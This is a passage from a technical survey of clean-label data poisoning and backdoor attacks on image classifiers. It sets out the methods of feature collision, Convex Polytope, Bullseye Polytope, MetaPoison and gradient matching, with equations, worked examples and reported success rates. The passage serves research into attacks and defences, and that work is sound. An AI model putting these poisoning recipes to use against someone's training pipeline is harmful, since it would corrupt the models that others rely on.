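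The claim that natural and planted backdoors are the same kind of learned feature seems largely right for objects and general features such as background colour. The difference in strength probably comes from the labels. In the original datasets, jeans appear next to guitars, motorcycles and horses, each with its own label, so jeans are poor evidence for any one class. When an attacker relabels images containing jeans as a single class, jeans become excellent evidence for that class. A natural backdoor of similar strength would need a dataset in which some incidental object almost always appeared with the same label, as the eyeglasses did with one person.

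## One altered image that changes one prediction

Shafahi and colleagues made a classifier misclassify a test image without any trigger by adding one altered, correctly labelled photograph to its training set. This worked on every target image they tried when they retrained only the last layer of the network. When they retrained all the layers, one altered photograph was not enough, but fifty, each with a faint copy of the target laid over it, succeeded about 60% of the time.

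### Koh and Liang's attack

A year earlier, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, changed predictions by altering photographs already in the training set. They trained a classifier to tell dogs from fish, using 900 ImageNet photographs of each. They kept the features of a pretrained Inception v3 network fixed and trained only a new last layer.

To decide how to alter a training image $x$, they compute

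$$g=-\nabla_\theta L(t)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(x)$$

where $L(t)$ is the loss on the target image and $L(x)$ is the loss on the training image. The part $-H^{-1}\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(x)$ is the formula given earlier for how the finished weights respond to a change in a pixel. Multiplying it by the gradient of the target's loss gives an estimate, for every pixel, of how much that loss would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter. The calculation is manageable here because only the last layer changes. With 2,048 weights, $H$ has only about four million entries.

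Koh and Liang moved every pixel of a training image one small step in whichever direction raised the model's loss on a target test image, cut back any change above a fixed limit, retrained the last layer, and repeated this 100 times. The original model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly, and they altered the training set separately for each of those 591. Altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to change the prediction for 335 of them (57%). Altering two was enough for 77%, and ten for all but one.

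The alterations are invisible, and possibly too small to be practical. Koh and Liang allowed only changes that leave an image's 8-bit pixel values the same, so saving the altered image in an ordinary file, which stores only those values, would erase the changes. Shafahi and colleagues instead describe the limit as two brightness levels out of 255, a change that a file would preserve. Measured in pixels, an altered image moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but measured in features it moved by about the corresponding average distance, so a defender who looked at features might notice it.

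### Matching the target's features

Shafahi and colleagues don't estimate influence at all. Given a base image $b$, such as a dog, and a target $t$, such as a fish, they search for the poison $p$ directly:

$$p=\arg\min_x\;\lVert f(x)-f(t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared distance between the features of the candidate and the target. It is small when the network's last layer receives nearly the same input for both images. The second term is the squared pixel difference between the candidate and the base image. It keeps the candidate looking like a dog, so that a human will label it "dog". The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. The result is called a feature collision.

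One image can satisfy both terms because many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in a feature. Suppose a feature is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by two brightness levels, and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by two, increases the feature by 200. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically move it by about 2.

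The search alternates between two steps:

$$\hat{x}_i=x_{i-1}-\lambda\,\nabla_x\lVert f(x_{i-1})-f(t)\rVert^2$$

$$x_i=\frac{\hat{x}_i+\lambda\beta\,b}{1+\lambda\beta}$$

The first step uses gradient descent on the pixels, with step size $\lambda$, to bring the image's features closer to the target's. The second step takes a weighted average of the new image and the base image. If $\lambda\beta$ is 0.25, the average is 80% new image and 20% base image, so a pixel that was 10 brightness levels from the base ends up 8 levels away. In their main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues stopped after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the poison's features came within 3 units of the target's, a distance at least as small as that between any two training images' features.

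### How the boundary turns

The poison's label makes the last layer's boundary turn, as in the earlier example with dogs and fish. A slightly different example shows how the boundary can turn without changing the predictions for other images. Suppose one feature separates dogs from fish, and a second is close to zero in almost every photograph but strong in the target. The training dogs are at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the training fish are at (5, 0) and (6, 0). The boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes is the line where the first feature equals 3.

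The attacker adds a poison at (5, 4), labeled "dog". This turns the widest-gap line by 45 degrees, to $x_1-x_2=3$. In this table, a positive score means "fish".

| Image | Features | Score before, $x_1-3$ | Score after, $x_1-x_2-3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison (labelled "dog") | (5, 4) | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Target fish | (5.2, 4) | 2.2 | −1.8 |
| Another unseen fish | (5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| An unseen dog | (1, 0.5) | −2.0 | −2.5 |

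Only the poison and the target change sides. The new line meets the old one where the second feature is zero, so ordinary photographs are hardly affected. A real network with 2,048 features probably has many directions in which ordinary images barely vary. Koh and Liang observed that their attack also pushed the training image in such a direction, and that the model overfitted along it.

### 1,099 attacks with one poison each

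Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on the same network and the same dog-or-fish task as Koh and Liang. After removing duplicates, they had 1,099 test images (698 dogs and 401 fish). For each test image, they made one poison to target it, then trained a new last layer from random weights on the 1,800 clean images and the poison.

All 1,099 attacks succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong class. Test accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and by 0.4 points in the worst case. The boundary turned by an average of 23 degrees, mostly during the first pass through the training data, which suggests the attack does not depend on long training. Limiting every pixel change to two brightness levels still gave 100% success.

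The setting strongly favours the attacker, as Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge. The last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 images to fit. With more weights than images and no duplicate images, the layer could fit any set of labels, so the trained network was certain to classify the poison as a dog. The target was so close to the poison in feature space that the network classified it as a dog too. When they added 900 cats as a third class, the network still fitted every training image, and the attack worked on all 100 targets tested.

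Koh and Liang expected their attack to become harder with more training images, and feature collision seems to have the same weakness. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) attacked a pretrained ResNet-18 whose features the attacker knew. Feature collision succeeded in only 15% to 35% of trials, even with 500 poisons per target. This is probably partly because the victim trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images using a network with 512 features, so its last layer could not fit every image.

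### When all the layers can change

Shafahi and colleagues also tested a small version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, that had already been trained on CIFAR-10 to a test accuracy of 74.5%. They added poisons to the training data and trained all the network's layers for ten more passes at a very low learning rate. This setting is harder for the attacker than one where the features are fixed, but easier than one where the victim trains from scratch, because the attacker could make the poisons on the exact network that the victim started from.

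In the first example, the target was an image of a plane and the single poison was an image of a frog. Their features were nearly identical before retraining. Retraining moved the poison's features back among those of the other frogs, but it left the target's among those of the planes and barely moved the decision boundary.

Shafahi and colleagues' explanation is that the poison relies on small flaws in the early layers, which turn a faint pattern of pixels into plane-like features. Training on the poison with the label "frog" pushes the network to correct those flaws, and the poison then has the features of an ordinary frog. Adversarial training, a common defence against altered test images, works the same way, by training the network on altered images with their correct labels. The result also fits Becker and colleagues' finding that a network can shift memorisation into earlier layers.

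To stop the network from separating the poison and the target, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before making the poison:

$$b\leftarrow\gamma\,t+(1-\gamma)\,b$$

With an opacity $\gamma$ of 0.3, a pixel with brightness 100 in the frog and 200 in the plane becomes 130. The picture now contains the plane, so correcting a flaw in the early layers no longer removes it.

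Shafahi and colleagues also made 50 poisons from 50 different frog images. To resist the attack, the network would have to find features that separate the target from all of them at once. In successful attacks, the network instead moved the target's features in among those of the frogs. The decision boundary turned by only a fraction of a degree, so this attack works quite differently from the last-layer attack. For one target, the attack failed if they made all the poisons from the same frog, skipped the feature matching, or left out the overlay.

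With 50 poisons and a 30% overlay, about 60% of attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. Each point on the graph comes from 30 trials, so the true rate here could plausibly be between about 42% and 75%. Success rose with more poisons and fell with a fainter overlay. The success rate was 53% for planes and frogs, and higher for planes the network was already unsure about. Fifty images are a small share of CIFAR-10's training set (0.1%), but still many more than one image.

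In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) later avoided using an overlay by applying Koh and Liang's approach to many images at once. They trained a small network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, altered the 100 images with the most useful influence on the target, and repeated the last of ten training passes with all layers free to change. Over 2,000 trials, the rate at which the network predicted the attacker's chosen class rose from 10% to 37%.

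The 10% comes from trying all ten classes for each of 200 test images, including the class the network already predicted. Without those trials, the success rate was about 30%. One pass gives the network little time to relearn its features, so the result is weak evidence about longer training. The effect also transferred only weakly between two architectures. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that the method changes behaviour reliably only for images, and that its effects on language models and other transformers shrink with longer training.

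### Whether an overlaid image is still clean

A 30% overlay can change a pixel by up to 76 brightness levels, compared with two in the tightest version of the last-layer attack. Shafahi and colleagues say that 30% overlays are often hard to recognise in CIFAR-10's small pictures, but 50% overlays are noticeable. They admit that the frogs overlaid with planes do not always look clean, while the dogs overlaid with birds look better.

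Their defence is that a reviewer would not know which image was the target and would not see the poisons side by side. This is plausible, but they did not test it on people. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons with altered pixels and unchanged labels. That figure covers a range of attacks, so it is weak evidence about overlays in particular.

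Most people would probably still label these pictures "frog", so the attack counts as clean-label, but some of the pictures visibly contain a second object.

Many ordinary photographs also contain a second object, as Volkov and colleagues found in ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by placing a much more visible copy of the target where it looks natural, such as a plane in the background of a frog picture. To make a system mistake Bob for Alice, the attacker could add Bob to group photographs that include Alice. Shafahi and colleagues did not try either idea.

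The closest natural counterpart to the attack is a real group photograph that is labelled "Alice" but also contains Bob. Several such photographs could plausibly cause a model to mislabel pictures of Bob as "Alice", especially if the dataset had few photographs labelled "Bob". A photograph of a frog with a plane in the background is less likely to do harm, because the plane would rarely look much like the one in a particular test image, and thousands of correctly labelled planes would counteract it.

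Koh and Liang come closest to testing a photograph of this kind. They took 30 pictures of Koh's dog and looked for one training image they could alter to raise the average loss on all of them. They used a photograph containing both a dog and a fish, and an invisible change to it flipped 16 of the 30 predictions.

The model was 77% confident about this photograph, the lowest figure in the training set. The next lowest was 90%, so by the earlier formula for one training step, the photograph had more than twice the leverage of the next image. Koh and Liang say that mislabelled images are good targets for the same reason. The photograph's ambiguity made the attack easier but did not cause the errors by itself, since the model had classified those 16 pictures correctly when the original photograph was in its training set.

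### Surrounding the target

Feature collision is also less reliable when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network. Two networks trained on the same photographs compute different features, so a poison that nearly matches the target's features in one network may be some distance from them in the other. Even a poison that is closer to the target than any other training image can fail, because the decision boundary may pass between them.

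Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, place several poisons around the target instead of on top of it. Their attack, Convex Polytope, is named after the shape whose corners are the poisons' features (with three poisons, a triangle). They prove that if the target's features lie inside this shape, every linear last layer that assigns all the poisons to one class also assigns the target to that class.

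This is because scores in the last layer are linear. If two poisons score 1 and 3 for "ship" over "frog", a target halfway between them scores 2, and no point between them can score below 1. If the target is outside the shape, a straight boundary can separate it from the poisons, so the guarantee fails.

For one surrogate network, the attacker solves

$$\min_{p_j,\;c_j}\;\Bigl\lVert f(t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,f(p_j)\Bigr\rVert^2\qquad\text{with}\quad c_j\ge0,\quad\sum_j c_j=1$$

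where the $p_j$ are the $k$ poisons, each within a limited pixel distance of its base image, and the $c_j$ are weights in an average. The loss is zero when some weighted average of the poisons' features equals the target's features. Zhu and colleagues add up this loss over as many as 18 surrogates. They also switch off random parts of each surrogate at every step, a technique called dropout, which has much the same effect as using more networks.

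The poisons also look cleaner because they no longer have to copy the target's features exactly. When Zhu and colleagues used feature collision against many surrogates at once, a fish's tail became visible in a picture of a hook. The Convex Polytope version showed almost no trace of the fish.

In the main test, the victim trained a new last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images, including five poisoned ships, and the target was one of 50 frogs. The poisons made up 1% of the training data and 10% of the ships. Across eight victim networks, feature collision never succeeded more than half the time, while Convex Polytope succeeded nearly half the time or more on most of them. Two of the eight had architectures that none of the surrogates used.

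This version almost always failed when the victim retrained all its layers. Zhu and colleagues then surrounded the target in the features of several layers at once. The success rate rose above 60% for every architecture among the surrogates, but the attack remained very difficult against GoogLeNet, which differs more from the surrogates' designs.

### Moving the target to the centre

The Convex Polytope loss reaches zero once the target is just inside the polytope formed by the poisons' features. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (*Bullseye Polytope*, 2020) found that the target therefore tends to stay near the edge, where a small difference in the victim model's features can put it outside. They fix the weight of each of the $k$ poisons at $1/k$, so the loss is zero only when the target's features equal the plain average of the poisons' features.

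This also removes the slowest part of the search, finding the weights, so making five poisons took 47 minutes instead of 1,002. In the last-layer setting, a version that averages several rounds of dropout raised the success rate by about 7 percentage points on average. When the victim retrained all its layers, the success rate rose by about 27 points.

To check that centring the target caused the gain, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed weights. The attack generally worked better when the weights were more equal, especially against unknown architectures. So the gain comes from the target's position and not merely from fixing the weights in advance.

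Attacks usually failed because the victim's training set contained clean frogs close enough to the target to keep it on the correct side of the decision boundary. Some of the poisoned ships were even classified as frogs. Increasing the number of poisons from three to ten raised the success rate from 28% to 58%, while larger pixel changes didn't help much beyond a certain point. Clean images near the target therefore give it some protection, and the attacker has to outnumber them.

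Aghakhani and colleagues tried to make the attack work on other photographs of the same object by averaging the features of several views of a car and surrounding that average with poisons. When they used five views instead of one and kept the number of poisons at five, success on unseen angles rose by more than 16 percentage points, to about 50%.

### Attacks on unknown networks

These success rates depend on how much the attacker knows. In most of the tests, the surrogates were trained on the same images as the victim's pretrained network. When Aghakhani and colleagues used surrogates trained on entirely different CIFAR-10 images, the success rate fell to 20–25%, and centring the target hardly helped.

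The number of surrogate networks also matters. In a common benchmark that gave the attacker just one network, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials when the victim used that same network, but in only 10% when the victim used the same architecture with different weights, and in 6% to 9% against other architectures. The attack remains strong when the attacker knows the victim's features, succeeding in 95% to 100% of trials in a 2026 CIFAR-10 test by Han and colleagues. But the victims in that test started from a known pretrained network, so the results are weak evidence of how well the attack works when the attacker has to guess which network the victim will use.

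## Poisoning a network that is trained from scratch

Feature collision and Bullseye Polytope require the attacker to predict the victim's features. In a network trained from scratch, those features form during training, which the poisons themselves affect. When Huang and colleagues tried feature collision on such networks, it failed at every budget they tested. The attacker therefore has to return to the two-level problem and estimate how the poisons will affect training. MetaPoison does this by simulating a few training steps. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a later attack that imitates the gradient of a mislabelled image. Both attacks work well on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can alter about 500 images, but much less well with 50.

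### Looking two steps ahead

MetaPoison starts with a partly trained surrogate, whose weights are $\theta_0$, and takes two ordinary training steps on data that includes the poisons:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\,G(\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\,G(\theta_1)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $G(\theta)$ is the gradient of the training loss at weights $\theta$, computed on the clean images and the poisons together. MetaPoison then changes the poisons' pixels to lower the attacker's loss at the end of those two steps:

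$$X_p\leftarrow X_p-\beta\,\nabla_{X_p}L_{\text{adv}}(x_t,y_{\text{adv}};\theta_2)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the size of the change to the poisons. The poisons' pixels affect the attacker's loss only through the weights. Changing a poison slightly also changes $\theta_2$ slightly, which changes the target's score.

The poisons have to push the weights in a useful direction at any point in the victim's training, so the 24 surrogates are all at different stages. After each change to the poisons, every surrogate trains for one more pass through the data, and any that finishes training restarts from new random weights. Huang and colleagues repeated this cycle 60 times. Leaving out the new random weights lowered the success rate from 60% to 51%. Looking nine steps ahead worked about as well as looking two.

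The poisons push the network only slightly at each training step. In one test with 10% of the dataset poisoned, improving the poisons lowered the attacker's loss after two steps from about 9 to about 4. The loss never fell below zero, as it would have had to for the average surrogate to misclassify the target. The same poisons still caused fully trained victim networks to do so, because the small pushes added up over thousands of steps.

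In one successful attack with 50 of these poisons, the poisoned images had features similar to those of the target's class in the early layers of the victim's network. Only in the last feature layer did they move close to their own class, and the target moved with them. In feature collision, by contrast, the poisons simply sit on top of the target in feature space.

### How often MetaPoison works

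In the main experiments, Huang and colleagues altered images of dogs so that the network would classify a target bird as a dog, and images of frogs so that it would classify a target plane as a frog. For each pair of classes, they made poisons for ten targets and trained six victim networks per target. When they altered 500 images, or 1% of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 40% to 90% of the time on every architecture and pair they tested. The rate was 72% for dogs and birds on ResNet20, a small residual network. Success fell most sharply when the share of altered images dropped from 1% to 0.1%, although a single altered dog image was occasionally enough to fool ResNet20.

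MetaPoison also outperformed feature collision in the setting that method was designed for, where the victim retrains a network that the attacker knows. It reached 100% success with about 25 poisons and no overlay.

The results for smaller budgets slightly overstate how effective the attack is. To test 50 poisons, for example, the researchers made 5,000 and used only 50 of them. At 500 images, a subset of a larger collection worked better than 500 poisons made as a set. That helps an attacker who can't control which images the victim downloads, but it also means that the attack takes more work than the poison budget suggests.

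Success also depends on chance in the victim's training. With 500 poisoned dog images aimed at one bird image, the researchers trained 300 victims that differed only in their random numbers, and about half of them classified the bird as a dog. The researchers then made five more sets of poisons with new random numbers and got almost the same split each time. The success rate is therefore reproducible, but a single training run would be a weak test of these poisons, nearly as weak as it would be for a natural one.

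Poisons made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other architectures, but poisons made on VGG13, an older design, succeeded much less often on ResNet20.

The hardest transfer test used Google Cloud AutoML, a service that trained a classifier on a customer's images without revealing the architecture or training settings. The researchers uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisons made on ResNet20 and trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded (only a few models), although the attacker knew nothing about the victim's network.

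MetaPoison can also cause a target image to be misclassified by altering training images from the target's own class. Altered bird images made all 20 victim networks misclassify a target bird, and altered plane images made 95% of them misclassify a target plane. However, the attack altered 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, which is every training image in the class.

### Imitating a mislabelled target

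*Witches' Brew* uses a simpler approximation than *MetaPoison*. A clean-label attacker can't add the target to the training data under the wrong label. But a training image affects the weights only through its gradient, so correctly labelled images with the same gradient as the mislabelled target would have the same effect.

The attacker therefore minimises

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta)=1-\frac{g_t\cdot g_p}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}$$

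$$g_t=\nabla_\theta L(x_t,y_{\text{adv}};\theta),\qquad g_p=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta L(x_i+\Delta_i,\,y_i;\theta)$$

The first gradient, $g_t$, is the one that the target $x_t$ would produce if it were in the training set with the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$. The second, $g_p$, is the sum of the gradients of the $P$ poisons. Each poison is a base image $x_i$ from the class $y_{\text{adv}}$, with pixel changes $\Delta_i$ and its correct label $y_i$. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed.

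The cosine does not depend on the gradients' lengths, which change so much during training that no fixed set of images could match them throughout. When Geiping and colleagues tried to match the lengths as well, the attack's success rate fell from 91% to 61%, although matching lengths worked better on very narrow networks.

To make the poisons, the attacker keeps the weights of one trained network fixed and adjusts the pixels of the base images for 250 steps, cutting back any change that exceeds the limit. At each step, the attacker shifts, crops or flips the images at random, because the victim will probably do the same. The attacker repeats the search from eight random starting points and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

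### An example with two weights

Suppose the network has only two weights, and the attacker wants it to classify a particular photograph of an otter as a Labrador. At the surrogate's weights, the gradient of the loss on that photograph, labeled "Labrador", is (3, 4), which has length 5. The attacker can alter two photographs of Labradors.

| | Before alteration | After alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the first Labrador | (2, −1) | (1.5, 0) |
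| Gradient of the second Labrador | (0, −1) | (−0.5, 2) |
| Sum, $g_p$ | (2, −2) | (1, 2) |
| Dot product with (3, 4) | −2 | 11 |
| Length of the sum | 2.83 | 2.24 |
| Cosine | −0.14 | 0.98 |
| $\mathcal{B}$ | 1.14 | 0.02 |

A training step moves the weights against the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the two photographs changes the otter's loss under the label "Labrador" by about −0.1 times the dot product. Before the alteration, the step raises this loss by 0.2, which pushes the network slightly away from the mistake. After the alteration, the step lowers the loss by 1.1, compared with 2.5 for a step on the mislabelled otter itself. Neither altered Labrador's gradient closely matches the otter's, with cosines of 0.60 and 0.63, but their errors mostly cancel when the two gradients are added.

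An unaltered photograph can have the same kind of effect. Any training image whose gradient has a positive dot product with (3, 4) pushes the network towards calling the otter a Labrador. Natural poisons, such as the dog images that datamodels identify as harming the classification of similar-looking cats, probably work this way. An attacker has the advantage of being able to make hundreds of images push towards the same error on the same target.

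### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues chose ten random combinations of target and poison class, made one set of poisons for each, and trained eight new victim networks per set. They cropped and flipped the training images in the usual way during training. The attacker altered 1% of the training set. Limits on pixel changes are in brightness levels out of 255.

| Victim | Pixel limit | Gradient matching | MetaPoison | Bullseye Polytope's objective | Feature collision's objective |
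|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer convolutional network | 32 | 86% | 35% | 79% | 53% |
| ResNet-18 | 16 | 90% | 43% | 4% | 1% |

MetaPoison's 35% is for a limit of 16 because it did worse with 32. The feature-based objectives do reasonably well on the shallow network but almost always fail on ResNet-18.

These results cover only ten combinations, and the standard errors were as large as 13 points. In a separate benchmark with 100 trials and a stricter limit of 8 levels, gradient matching had a 45% success rate on ResNet-18, compared with 0% for feature collision and Convex Polytope.

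Xu, Zhang and colleagues ran the best later check in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025). They tried to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 plane images misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and trained eight victim networks for each of these 900 attacks. With 1% of the training images poisoned, gradient matching succeeded 79% of the time on average, though the rate varied widely between targets. The attacker knew the training set, the architecture and the training procedure.

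*Witches' Brew* was also the first clean-label attack to cause targeted errors in modern networks trained from scratch on all of ImageNet. Geiping and colleagues used ten targets and trained one victim network for each. On ResNet-18, the attack succeeded 80% of the time when it altered 0.05% of the training images by at most 8 brightness levels. With only ten trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%.

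All the poisons come from one class, and an ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, so that budget of 0.05% of the dataset is about half of the class. The researchers tested other ImageNet architectures with a budget of 0.1%, which is nearly the whole class.

They also trained Google Cloud AutoML models on ImageNet with 0.1% of the images poisoned to attack a single target. Each pixel could change by up to 32 levels, a looser limit than before. One of five models assigned the target to the attacker's class, and all five ranked that class among their top five predictions.

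### Computing cost

Geiping and colleagues calculate that making one set of poisons with MetaPoison takes as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data. Gradient matching takes roughly as much as one pass. It needs only one surrogate, doesn't simulate any training steps, and uses only the poisons in its calculations, whereas each of MetaPoison's simulated steps also includes clean images.

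The difference in compute hardly matters to a determined attacker on CIFAR-10, where Huang and colleagues used MetaPoison to make 500 poisons in about six GPU-hours. But it determines whether the attack is practical on ImageNet, where gradient matching took less than four GPU-hours for ResNet-18 and MetaPoison would have taken an estimated 500 GPU-days or more. The attacker can also use a public pretrained network as the surrogate instead of training one on ImageNet.

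Gradient matching became the usual baseline because it needs little compute and has higher success rates. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024), Souri, Bansal and colleagues call gradient alignment the "gold standard" for clean-label poisoning. Han and colleagues still used gradient matching as a test attack in 2026, with 20 targets and 500 poisons on CIFAR-10. The method is also easy to adapt. Later attacks keep the objective but select or generate better base images, or replace the target's gradient with one that trains the network to respond to a trigger.

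### Why one surrogate can be enough

It is not obvious that gradient matching should work against a network trained from scratch. The attacker matches gradients at one set of weights, those of a surrogate network that is already trained, while the victim starts from random weights and passes through thousands of other sets.

Geiping and colleagues prove that minimising the victim's training loss can also minimise the attacker's loss. They assume that, from some step onwards, the cosine between the gradients of the two losses stays above a fixed positive number. If the training steps are also small enough, the attacker's loss falls at every step and its gradient shrinks to zero.

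The argument is heuristic because the attack doesn't guarantee the condition on the cosine. The researchers acknowledge that they optimise the match only at the surrogate's weights. The condition also concerns the gradient of the entire training set, and with a 1% budget, 99% of those images are clean. Suppose the clean images in the otter example have a combined gradient of (−2, −1.5). Adding the poisons gives (−1, 0.5), and a step in that direction raises the otter's loss by about 0.1, even though the poisons' gradient matches the otter's almost perfectly. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the network will misclassify the target, because the loss can be high where its gradient is zero.

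The evidence that the match carries over is empirical. In measurements taken while training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the cosine stayed positive on average throughout training on the poisoned dataset but became negative on the clean one. Ordinary training therefore works against the attacker, and the poisons have just enough effect to reverse its direction.

A likely explanation is that the altered images pick up some of the target's visual features, as MetaPoison's poisons seem to do. Images that share features with the target should have similar gradients in many networks, not only in the surrogate. With no limit on the pixel changes, the best poison is a copy of the target, and its gradient matches at every set of weights. Tighter limits leave the poisons less like the target. Souri and colleagues found that 50 poisons on CIFAR-10 succeeded 20% of the time with a limit of 16 levels, and never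 with a limit of 8 or 12.

### Augmentation, architecture and small budgets

Cropping and flipping the training images disrupts poisons that were not designed to withstand it. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded every time against networks trained without crops or flips. When the networks were trained with both and the attacker did not account for this, success fell to 33%. Including random crops and flips in the search for poisons raised it to 91%.

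Poisons succeed less often when the victim network has a different architecture from the network used to make them. In the benchmark with 100 trials, poisons made on ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18, 36% on MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11. Making the poisons on two networks of each type raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%, but those networks included the victim's architecture.

The attack can still work when the victim trains on only part of the poisoned dataset. On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues let the victim train on a random half of it, and all five attacks succeeded. With only 30% of the data, three of the five did. Dividing the poisoned images between several targets reduces success more. With 1% of CIFAR-10 altered, the success rate fell from 90% for one target to 65% each for two and 36% each for four.

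The main weakness of gradient matching is that it works less well with small budgets. This table combines gradient matching results on ResNet-18 from Geiping and colleagues and from Souri and colleagues.

| Dataset | Images altered | Share of the dataset | Share of the poisoned class | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1% | 10% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0% |
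| ImageNet | About 640 | 0.05% | About 50% | 80% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.008% | About 8% | 10–20% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 0.004% | About 4% | 0% |

Poisoning 0.05% of the dataset never succeeded on CIFAR-10 but succeeded 80% of the time on ImageNet, so the share of the dataset is a poor guide to how hard an attack is. The number of poisons seems to matter more, and their share of the class may too. In Xu and colleagues' tests on TinyImageNet, which has 500 training images per class, attacks with 50 poisons succeeded between 25% and 94% of the time, depending on the targets and the attacker's class.

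The figures for small budgets are also uncertain. Souri and colleagues measured gradient matching as a baseline for their own, stronger attack. Xu and colleagues got better results with 50 poisons on CIFAR-10, ranging from 26% for dogs that were hard to poison to 66% for easy ones. However, they chose dogs because the class is generally easy to poison.

### Vision transformers and exact gradients

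Most recent tests still use ResNets and VGG networks, so there is much less evidence about vision transformers. In 2023, Peery adapted gradient matching to a transformer in *Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks* because nobody had yet investigated how vulnerable transformers were.

The most informative results come from a defensive use of poisoning. In *Data Taggants*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) altered ImageNet images so that the dataset's owner could later detect whether somebody had trained a model on them. The owner secretly chooses several images, assigns them random labels, and uses gradient matching to alter the training images so that any model trained on them should give those labels. The researchers changed 0.1% of the dataset by up to 16 brightness levels, then trained a small vision transformer from scratch with strong augmentation. When the secret images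 were real photographs from the test set, the model never ranked the assigned label first, but it ranked the label in its top ten 27.5% of the time, compared with 1% by chance.

Targeted poisoning seems to have failed here, but it isn't clear that the transformer was the reason. The budget covered several targets at once, so each had at most about 130 poisons. Gradient matching also does badly on ResNet-18 with 100 poisons.

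Augmentation greatly affected the success rate. When the targets were images of random pixels, which are easier to poison, the transformer's top prediction was the chosen label 10% of the time under strong augmentation and 57.5% under a simpler kind. If the dataset's owner assumed the wrong kind of augmentation, the rate fell below 3%. The poisoning also transferred poorly between transformers and ResNets, with the chosen label in the top ten predictions at most 12.5% of the time. A modern training procedure that the attacker can't predict may therefore protect a model more than its architecture does.

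Better approximations may also help attackers. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, calculate exact gradients through an entire training run, as MAGIC does. This was impractical for deep networks when MetaPoison appeared. Their method saves the network's state at a few points and reruns the steps between them as needed. A run of 100,000 steps, for example, would need about 50 saved states and the equivalent of six training runs.

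With standard training procedures, the gradients were often infinite and generally useless. The researchers had to make training respond more smoothly to changes in the data, for instance by using wider networks and scaling down the final outputs. They then used the gradients to poison CIFAR-10, which lowered test accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack of this kind had lowered it only to 91%.

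That was an availability attack in which the attacker could change only a limited number of images but could change each by any amount, so it is only indirect evidence about clean-label attacks on a single target. The gradients are also exact for only one training run, so an attacker would probably still have to average over many runs, each requiring several times as much computation as training alone.

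## Hard images and generated images as starting points for an attack

In most clean-label attacks, the attacker picks base images at random, but some images make much better poisons than others. Images that are hard to classify work especially well for planting a backdoor, because a network relies more on the trigger when the rest of the picture doesn't clearly match the label. An attacker can make ordinary images harder, search a dataset for hard ones, or generate new images to suit the attack. Each approach raises success rates, often by a lot. The results suggest how an image's natural difficulty contributes to harm, although in every experiment the attacker added a trigger or altered the pixels.

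### Why a trigger fails on easy images

In the original backdoor attack, published in 2017, the attacker pastes a small pattern onto random images and labels them all as the target class. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) reports that about 75 such images were enough to plant a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network, but that the wrong labels made the attack detectable. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and inspected the 300 training images with the highest loss. These included about 20 of the 100 poisoned images, whose labels were plainly wrong.

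The simplest clean-label attack is to paste the pattern only onto images of the target class and leave the labels unchanged. This attack barely works. Even when Turner and colleagues put the pattern on 1,250 of a class's 5,000 training images, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

The reason is that a correctly labelled bird already looks like a bird. Its loss is low with or without the trigger, so training hardly changes the weight that the network gives to the trigger. For example, suppose a network adds the evidence for "bird" in the picture to the evidence from the trigger, and a total of 4 gives "bird" a probability of 98%. Suppose also that training continues until every poisoned image reaches this total. The last column shows the result when the attacker adds the trigger to a test image of a truck, which scores −6 without it.

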